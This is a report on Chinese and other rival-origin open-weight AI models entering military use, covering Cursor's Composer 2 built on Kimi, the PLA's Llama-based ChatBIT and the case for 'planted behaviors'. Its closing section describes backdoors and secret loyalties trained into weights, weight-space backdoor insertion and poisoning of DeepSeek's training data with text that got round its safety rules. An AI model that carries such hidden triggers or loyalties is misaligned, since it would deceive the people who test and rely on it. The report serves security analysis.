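# Open-weight AI models from rival states in military use, and the risk of planted behaviors

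## What open-weight models are and how they reach armed forces

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download such a model, alter it and run it on their own computers, usually without seeing its training data. Many of the most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A model is rival-origin if it comes from a firm or institute in a state that the user's government treats as an adversary, so these Chinese models are rival-origin for American and allied users. Chinese military researchers have also used a rival-origin model, building a system for military use called ChatBIT from Llama, which was developed by the American company Meta. Such models give armed forces and their suppliers a capable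 system that they can keep and adapt themselves, but the maker may have secretly trained something harmful into it.

Through the coding tool Cursor, a Chinese model came close to the American military without anyone choosing it for military work. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, under its own brand. After users spotted references to "Kimi" and pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing (eWeek, 2026, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*). In August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. SpaceX is a defense supplier and makes the AI model Grok, which the Pentagon added to its generative AI portal at the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT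 join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A Pentagon supplier thus came to own a product whose flagship model was built on Chinese weights. No public evidence shows that Composer has written military software. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk".

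### Weights, fine-tuning and derivative models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens of a prompt into lists of numbers, combines these with its weights by multiplication and addition in one layer after another, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

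Training is the search for weights that make these probabilities accurate. The developer starts from random numbers, feeds in real text and measures how low a probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If θ stands for all the weights, the error on one token is L(θ) = −log p(next token | preceding tokens), and each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient, ∇L, lists how strongly the error responds to a change in each weight, and η is a small step size. Training takes a very large number of these steps. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion weights, on 36 trillion tokens, according to figures Luong (2026) compiled in *Two Loops* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

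Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. It works much like the original training, but starts from weights that somebody else has already trained. If the base model has weights θ₀, the adapted model has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the sum of all the small changes made during fine-tuning. An army that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its field manuals pays only to produce Δ, which is why the method is so cheap. But it also inherits all of θ₀, and fine-tuning on the manuals changes only the behavior they relate to.

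A model made by altering another model's weights is called a derivative, and Composer 2 is more heavily altered than most. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps. Cursor's engineers first continued the general training of Kimi K2.5 on a large body of data, mostly code. Most of the computing in this stage went into texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase raised the limit to 256,000 so that the model could take in large projects at once. A brief round of fine-tuning on specific coding tasks followed. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. To check that the first stage helped the last, the engineers ran the process on a smaller model, also Chinese, from Alibaba's Qwen family.

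A Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model, eWeek reported. That is a fair answer to the charge that Cursor had merely relabeled Kimi. But it is a poor measure of what the final model inherited, because it gives little idea of which of the base model's behaviors the later training affected.

A model can also pick up another model's behavior without its developer getting the other model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly with its reasoning model R1, using its outputs to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that cost less to run, as Luong notes. Some of these models therefore combine an American base with behavior learned from a Chinese model, and a buyer who checks only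 the origin of the base will be misled. Other developers distill without permission. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to MeriTalk. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers were also training domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

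### Why nobody can read weights for intent

A program's source code is a list of instructions that people write and read. If a programmer hides a rule in it, such as one that corrupts the program's results after a certain date, some line has to contain that date and the comparison. A patient reviewer can find that line, although reviewers do miss such lines.

A weights file has no such line. Part of the problem is size. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in autumn 2026, has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and reading them at one per second would take about 95,000 years. The more basic problem is that a single weight means nothing by itself. It contributes a little to a great many outputs, and its contribution depends on the input and the other weights. An engineer with the file can reproduce every multiplication that led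 to a given answer, but cannot use those multiplications to reliably predict how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have methods for identifying some of the concepts a model uses internally, but these fall well short of listing everything the model would do.

Developers rarely let users inspect the training data, which is where any planted behavior would have entered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. "Open" therefore means less for open-weight models than it does for software. Users get a finished model and full rights to modify it, but without a full account of how it was made, they learn about its behavior mainly by running it.

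### What local hosting protects against

Complaints about foreign AI models tend to conflate three risks: the developer may receive the user's data, supply or support may stop, and the weights may contain unwanted behavior. Local hosting, which means running the model on the user's own computers so that prompts do not go to the developer, affects each risk differently.

The risk most people have in mind is that data will reach the developer. When someone types into a Chinese developer's app, or connects software to the developer's servers, every prompt goes to that developer, and a military user's prompts alone could reveal plans or weaknesses. Local hosting prevents this. The House committees judged that Airbnb substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China by running Chinese models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence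 on Chinese AI* (2026). On a network with no outside connection, prompts cannot reach the developer. A locally hosted model with permission to open connections and send files could in principle still leak data, but the cause would be the model's behavior rather than the server's location.

Hosting a model locally reduces the risk of a cut-off but does not eliminate it. A downloaded copy keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt, changes the license or falls under an export ban, but a user who loses access to later versions is left with a copy that becomes outdated. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned that newer Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Replacing a model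 may also take time. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that swapping out one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months.

American suppliers also carry a cut-off risk. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force wrote to many of the country's biggest military contractors that the software they use for weapons and control systems had to be free of Anthropic's products by September 1. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) connects the episode to a public feud between Anthropic's chief executive and the Defense Secretary over limits the company had tried to put on military use. Such episodes make models that a buyer can keep more attractive, and CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* had already pointed to preliminary evidence that open models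 could help the Pentagon with supplier diversity and long-term maintenance. Holding the weights protects a buyer if the developer withdraws, but it would not have helped in this case because the Air Force itself told contractors to remove the products.

Hosting a model locally does not remove the risk from behavior in its weights, because that behavior arrives in the same file as the capability. The behavior may be fairly visible, such as refusals and slanted answers that follow a government's content rules. It may also be an accidental weakness the developer missed, or a planted behavior, meaning a harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained into the model and concealed from its users. Disconnecting the server also makes the user more dependent on its own testing, because nobody outside can see the model misbehave and the developer cannot send a correction.

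### How far adoption has gone

Chinese models have spread because they are good and cheap. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a composite index of ability as of January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The chairmen of the two House committees want fewer American companies to use such models, but in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) they acknowledged the lower costs, easier customization and reduced reliance on a handful of closed providers. Developers also have commercial reasons to give weights away. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing weights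 lets a model spread on other people's machines.

Downloads are the broadest measure of use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' finding that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository of open models. On Hugging Face, the public site where most developers share models, Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026, by Luong's count, more than any other family. A download may lead to a brief experiment or no use at all, while a single copy inside a large company can serve millions of people. Many of the derivatives are probably hobby projects, and neither figure separates military users from everyone else.

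The company cases show more about how people use the models. IANS reported that Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and in a second system that summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs, though it said it could drop most of them almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so no contract or invoice records the use, which makes it hard to see from outside.

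All of this is civilian use, and a rental platform's help desk has little in common with a military network. The figures don't directly measure use by armed forces, but they are relevant to military suppliers, which hire from the same pool of engineers and face similar cost pressure.

How much a user gives up by choosing an open-weight model depends on how far it trails the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was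 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other estimates put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data and inflate scores, so Raschka's estimate of three months may well understate the lag on unfamiliar work. All of these lags are under a year, though, and a model that far behind is probably good enough for many military office and coding tasks.

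For an American unit that has to hold the weights itself, the more relevant comparison is between Chinese and American open-weight models. When the House committees wrote their report, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny. Less than two weeks after the report appeared, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the closed frontier. By that measure, refusing Chinese weights now sets such a unit back about three months, a real but manageable disadvantage.

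### The routes to a military user

The simplest route is direct download. An engineer in a military laboratory downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on the laboratory's own documents and runs the result on a closed network. No seller is involved, so a procurement office has no purchase to check. The best public evidence of this practice comes from China, where ChatBIT is one example. IANS reported that the House committees also found Chinese military procurement records, including a July tender that required a cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek and a separate project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These models are domestic for the Chinese military, so the tenders show that isolated military hosting is practical, but they are not evidence that anyone has risked using a rival's weights this way.

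A model can also arrive inside a contractor's product. For example, the military might buy a tool for searching documents or planning maintenance that contains an open-weight model because that was the cheapest component that worked. In that case a supplier, or a supplier's supplier, chose the rival state's model without the armed force making that decision. The Air Force's letter about Anthropic suggests that commercial AI in general can realistically reach the military this way. An order to remove a company's products from weapons software makes sense only if the products were already there or the Air Force could not rule it out. The letter concerned an American company, so it is not evidence that Chinese models are in weapons software.

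Code written by an AI coding assistant can enter a military system even if the model never does. A developer at a contractor asks the assistant for a function and pastes the answer into a program, which the contractor delivers to the customer. Rules about which models may run on military networks do not cover this case, and neither does local hosting by the armed force, because only the model's output reaches the military system. That output is ordinary source code, so people can read, test and scan it, but this protects the customer only if they do. Developers across the United States use Chinese models to review code as well as to write it, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, and a review by the same model that wrote the code is a weak check. In May 2026, the consulting firm and defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton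 tested this route in more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. In some of the trials, the user posed as a developer at a US defense contractor. Because these users were invented, the trials provide evidence about the models but do not show how many real defense developers rely on them.

All of these routes are harder to police when a derivative's origin is hidden. The record of which models, data and developers a system descends from is its provenance, and nothing in a weights file guarantees that this record survives when the model is renamed. Cursor's users had a similar surprise before Composer 2. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reported that when the original Composer came out, developers in several countries noticed Chinese text in the code it generated, and that users found that SWE-1.5, the model of a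 rival American coding tool, Windsurf, also ran on a Chinese system. Outsiders caught both Composer models by traces that Cursor had left behind, Chinese text for the first and references to Kimi for the second. A vendor that removed such traces would have been harder to catch, and a derivative of a derivative, two or three companies removed from the original download, would be harder still to trace. In the House Homeland Security Committee's report, the chairmen of the House committees also warned that a renamed model can end up in one product after another and keep what its first developer trained into it, without buyers learning where it came from.

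A company that doesn't disclose which model its product is built on is not necessarily acting in bad faith. In a public statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor on Composer 2 and said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership. All three companies knew which model it was, but Cursor's customers did not. Cursor's dependence on Moonshot's model may also be temporary, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware.

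There is little public evidence about American defense suppliers' use of Chinese models. When the House chairmen opened their investigation in April 2026, they wrote to Anysphere of a "growing risk" that software across the economy, the government and the defense industrial base "will come to depend" on Chinese models, MeriTalk reported. That warning was about future dependence. They went on to examine a rental platform, a food delivery service and a maker of coding tools, which they called illustrative and not exhaustive. The closest link any of the three has to the military is through Cursor's new owner. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so they may know of cases they have not published.

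## How Chinese military researchers adapted Llama

The clearest public case of military researchers adapting a rival state's open-weight model is ChatBIT, a Llama-based system that answers questions on military subjects. Six Chinese researchers, two of them at military institutes, described it in a June 2024 paper. The paper became international news on November 1, when Reuters reported on it in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). On the same day, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) surveyed similar work for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington.

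### The ChatBIT paper

ChatBIT was designed for open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information such as news reports and technical publications. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that the language models then in use hallucinated, or produced fluent but false statements, too badly for this work. The researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Pomfret and Pang quote their plan to explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making" later.

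Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials probably gave the model its name. A fourth came from Minzu University. The other two belonged to separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Reuters counted three institutions, two of them under the academy, but the paper's record lists four affiliations. Beijing's municipal science foundation funded the work. ChatBIT therefore looks more like a university project with military partners than one the high command ordered, although its intended users were military.

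The adaptation probably needed little computing. Cheung describes a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and cites the ChatBIT paper when discussing LoRA's military use. A language model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W′ = W + BA. A typical matrix in the 13-billion-weight Llama has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, a common choice, the engineers train about 82,000 numbers for that matrix, or 0.3 percent as many. A university laboratory can easily do this. As with any fine-tuned model, nearly everything ChatBIT could do came from the training of its base model.

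Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets fine-tuning data against original training data. Vicuna, a well-known 2023 chatbot also based on Llama, was fine-tuned on only about 70,000 conversations. But Pineau seems right to doubt what the researchers had achieved. A dataset of that size can teach a model to answer in a certain manner and on certain topics, but it adds only a modest number of new facts.

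### Which Llama the researchers used

Accounts differ on whether the base model was the first Llama or Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung also names Llama 2, but says it was trained on one trillion tokens and cites Meta's paper of February 2023. Both details fit the first Llama, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens.

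The base model was almost certainly the first Llama, as details in the Chinese paper also suggest. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals that Meta dropped for the second generation, and they compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, which began as a fine-tuned version of the first Llama. By June 2024 the base model was sixteen months old, and Meta had published two newer generations.

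### What the evaluation measured

Zhang and colleagues put questions on military knowledge to ChatBIT and Vicuna-13B and scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two long-established measures of how closely a text matches a reference text that the testers have chosen. BLEU looks at runs of one to four words in the model's answer. In its usual form,

BLEU = b · exp(¼ · (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)),

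where pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, and b is a penalty for answers that are too short. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 work from the other side and count how many of the reference's single words and word pairs recur in the answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna on all four measures, by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L. These margins are small if the scores run from 0 to 100, as they usually do. None of the measures tests whether an answer is true. If the reference gives a missile's range as 300 kilometers, an otherwise identical answer that says 3,000 would score almost full marks, while a correct answer in different words would score badly. Word overlap is therefore a poor way to find out whether the researchers reduced hallucination, as they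 had set out to do. Vicuna was also a weak baseline. By Cheung's account, Chinese researchers regarded the lack of Chinese data as one of Llama's main weaknesses, so almost any model with further training on Chinese military dialogues should have matched Chinese reference answers better.

The paper also includes example answers, which Cheung summarizes. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT accurately described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. On a question about two Chinese metrics for evaluating weapons, ChatBIT gave an in-depth analysis and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples show accuracy more directly than the scores do, but the researchers chose them, so they may not be representative.

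The figure of 90 percent of GPT-4's ability, which people have associated with ChatBIT since the Reuters story, describes Vicuna. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as "ChatGPT-4", and Cheung traces the number to the announcement of Vicuna in March 2023. Vicuna's developers claimed only 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, an older and less capable system than GPT-4. They used GPT-4 as the judge and called their test non-scientific. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with GPT-4 in their abstract.

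There is also no evidence that anyone used ChatBIT for real intelligence work. Pomfret and Pang report that the researchers did not say whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Cheung reports that the academy's experts considered it ready to answer military questions and analyze situations, but their own institution had helped build it.

### Other military work on Llama

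ChatBIT was one of several projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft, used Llama 2 to plan how an aircraft in combat should jam enemy radar. Cheung describes a design in which Llama chose the general settings for the jamming, and smaller programs that learn by trial and error made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. The researchers define the reward themselves, so the result shows that Llama helped inside their simulator, but not how the system would fare against a real radar operator.

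Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to make decisions for computer-generated forces, the simulated soldiers and vehicles that trainees face in war games. Police researchers studied using Llama to summarize incident reports and rank emergencies, and trials were under study in the city of Yueqing. The text of Cheung's article describes studies and a simulation, although the heading above it calls the police and jamming systems "deployed".

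Patent applications offer further evidence, though it is easy to read too much into them. Haver (2025), writing for the security company Recorded Future, examined Chinese military patent applications and purchasing records in *Artificial Eyes*. One application, filed by the National University of Defense Technology in October 2024, repeatedly refers to Llama 2 and Code Llama in describing a system for processing satellite images. Another, from the Academy of Military Science, lists OpenAI's GPT-4, three versions of Llama, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. Google DeepMind never released those three models to the public, so the list is probably a survey of the field rather than a record of what the inventors ran. Haver nevertheless judges it very likely that the PLA and its suppliers have built intelligence tools on foreign models, including Meta's.

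Llama came closest to a military product at DataExa, a Xiamen company that lists several branches of the PLA as customers. In 2023 DataExa advertised a "military large model" for tasks including intelligence analysis and command. It had built the model on an in-house platform that integrated Llama, BLOOM (an international research model) and ChatGLM (a Chinese model from Tsinghua University and the firm Zhipu). But the company's video shows the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, so Llama's role in the finished product is uncertain.

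### Why Meta could not enforce its ban

Meta's terms prohibit using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" or to develop weapons. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that "any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized". The company also said it has measures against misuse but did not specify them.

An open-weight license depends almost entirely on the good faith of whoever has the file. Meta cannot see a downloaded copy running or switch it off. It learned of ChatBIT because the builders published a paper, and it would have had nothing to object to if they had kept quiet. It is hard to imagine a lawsuit for breach of license reaching Chinese military institutes. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, makes the same point about Llama 3, whose policy also bans military applications,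 and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers".

Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week copies were circulating freely on the internet. After that, tightening the terms could affect honest users and later versions, but not those copies.

Keeping the weights private gives a developer more control over a model but doesn't keep out determined military researchers. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, still used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic could at least close an account if it detected such use.

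On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta had probably prepared the decision before the story about ChatBIT appeared, because some of the partners had already begun working with Llama. The decision lifted a restriction that had held back American contractors, which had legal and business reasons to comply, but had not stopped Chinese military researchers.

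China's gain from Llama's openness is harder to measure. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Reuters he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". ChatBIT was a small improvement on an aging model. The researchers probably gained more from practice in adapting language models to military work, a skill they could apply to any other open model. Within months, Chinese developers had released much better ones.

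### The turn to Chinese models

Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT paper's two military authors, is also the first inventor named on a patent application that the Academy of Military Science filed in December 2024. Haver describes the invention as a method for turning English-language websites into Chinese intelligence briefs. The application still lists Llama and BLOOM as possible base models, but it also lists ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the Chinese firm Baichuan.

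Later that month DeepSeek released its V3 model, and in January 2025 it released its reasoning model, R1. References to DeepSeek appeared in Chinese military purchasing records in February. In March, FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the PLA was using the company's models in several non-combat roles and testing whether they might suit combat. TRS, which sells open-source intelligence tools to the military, built R1 into a model for simulating crises and wars. TRS says the customers for its intelligence model include the PLA's National Defense University.

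Counts of DeepSeek's appearances in purchasing records depend on the method. Haver found more than 150 by late May 2025 but included repeated references to the same documents. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of distinct documents over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Requests for DeepSeek are thus a tiny share of what the PLA buys, but both Haver and Reuters found that it appeared far more often than its Chinese competitors.

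The notices are a better guide to the intended work than the totals. For their April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of AI-related PLA purchasing documents from three years. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes more notices from the US House committees' November 2026 report.

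| Date of notice | Model requested | Purpose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Local use on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where personnel practice attacks on computer systems | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modeling electromagnetic and infrared signatures | McFaul and Bresnick |
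| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system | IANS |

Another undated request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and one was for using DeepSeek in propaganda and "psychological attack". *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the House committees also found interest in generating medical records and supporting clinical decisions. The American studies may describe the same cyber range purchase twice, because the July notice that the House committees cite calls for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases used in the March 2025 notice.

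Notices show what units wanted to buy, but the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and Reuters could not establish that all the products in its documents existed. Some of the claims about these products are also advertising. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The P60, a vehicle with DeepSeek's technology on board that Norinco unveiled in February 2025, is a more tangible case. It drives itself at 50 kilometers an hour on combat-support tasks.

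Part of the apparent shift from Llama to DeepSeek may simply reflect the difference between research and purchasing, because the evidence for the two periods differs in kind. Llama appears in research papers, patents and one vendor's platform, while the purchasing notices that name a model mostly name Chinese ones. One exception is an August 2024 tender from an institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation that specified an OpenAI interface. Haver concludes that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology. Researchers can experiment with any model they can download, but a purchasing office has to specify one it is willing to depend on. The timing doesn't fit a simple switch either, since DataExa was using ChatGLM in 2023 and the request for GLM came a month before the world heard of ChatBIT.

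Chinese military researchers also kept using American models by distilling them. But *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) points out that Chinese journals often take one to two years to publish such work, so the papers mostly reflect experiments on the American models of 2023 and 2024. They give little evidence of what the same laboratories are doing now.

### Whether Llama's origin worried them

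The ChatBIT researchers named hallucination as the obstacle to military use. Chinese researchers whom Cheung surveyed in 2024 complained that Llama's training data was too general, contained too little Chinese and lacked military knowledge. All these complaints are about quality and could apply to a model from any country.

Military writers did discuss other security risks. Haver recounts a November 2023 article in which researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that competitors could use generative AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. It raises the difficulty of training models on state secrets, and lists data leaks, bias and the impossibility of explaining a model's answers among the reliability problems. The article does not suggest that a rival might also mislead analysts through behaviors planted in their own model.

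Other military researchers, from PLA Unit 96941, wanted a model to summarize software code but considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information, Aaj News reports. They had GPT-3.5 summarize code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that they could run it entirely inside military networks. This addresses the risk that secrets will reach OpenAI, but the researchers evidently accepted GPT-3.5 as a teacher, and its behavior could still carry over to the domestic model.

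The only Chinese writers who objected to a model's nationality as such were outside the military. In June 2024, academics at the People's Public Security University, which trains police, pointed out that an American company had developed ChatGPT, largely from English texts. They feared that "Western capitalist values" would seep into intelligence work, according to Haver. American critics make much the same complaint about Chinese models that follow Beijing's content rules. The complaint concerns a slant that anyone can observe by asking political questions, not a behavior that someone has hidden.

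Cheung and Lau report that some PLA analysts worry that the open-source parts of DeepSeek's ecosystem could expose code, leak data or allow adversaries to manipulate the system. The analysts recommend verification, digital watermarks for tracing and stricter authentication. Of the concerns in the Chinese military writing that the American studies summarize, these are the closest to a concern about planted behaviors, but they are about outsiders tampering with a Chinese model. None of the writers whom Haver, Cheung, or Cheung and Lau discuss raises the possibility that Meta, or anyone in the American government, had trained something hidden into Llama.

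That is weak evidence about what the Chinese military believes. The American analysts were tracing how the PLA uses AI, and they might have left out articles on the security of foreign models. A Chinese security office that distrusted Llama would also have little reason to publish its assessment. The papers do show that some researchers at military institutes were willing to build on a rival's weights and publish the result under their own names. The risk they took was modest, because ChatBIT's training data came from the internet and a hidden fault in a research prototype would have done the PLA very little harm.

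The preference for domestic models in purchasing records could mean that the PLA is more suspicious of foreign models when a system enters service. Chinese writers speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", which Reuters explains as less dependence on Western technology and more control over critical digital infrastructure. McFaul and Bresnick also found that many PLA notices require domestic technology. But DeepSeek's models were much better than the first Llama, stronger in Chinese and free to download, so a buyer who cared only about performance would have switched to them at about the same time.

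Chips are a useful comparison because the domestic product was weaker. At least some Chinese military buyers will accept a rival's technology when it is the best they can get. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, given the security concerns. The PLA laboratory that wanted to model infrared signatures in May 2025 asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which American export controls bar from China.

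The same request also shows that a Chinese label does not guarantee that a model was developed entirely in China. The laboratory wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B" on those chips. The only model of that size in DeepSeek's R1 family is a distilled model based on Meta's Llama 3, so the laboratory was very likely asking for a version of Llama again.

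## What would count as a planted behavior

The Chinese researchers who built on Llama gave no sign of worrying that Meta had hidden something in it. We need to define a planted behavior to judge whether they should have worried, and whether an American unit should worry about Qwen or Kimi. A planted behavior meets four conditions: someone trained it into the weights, did so deliberately, concealed it from users, and meant it to serve their own interests or those of whoever they work for. A behavior that fails one of these conditions can still be dangerous, but it usually needs a different remedy.

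"Trained in" means that the behavior is in the weights, not in the software around them, even if it was added by editing a finished model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes inserting hidden behaviors by changing a small share of the weights, using gradients to choose which ones. Someone other than the developer can also plant a behavior. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recount how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used as training data for R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules.

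The closest published term is "secret loyalty". *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses it for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a specific actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who run, test or use the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use more technical criteria. The behavior must be installed before deployment, absent outside its activation condition, hidden well enough that the model does not reveal it, and harmful when active. Their criteria leave out intent, which they did not need because they installed the behavior themselves. A tester could in principle measure each criterion, but nobody can measure intent in a weights file, so a test can show at most that a model behaves as if someone had planted something.

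### Trigger and payload

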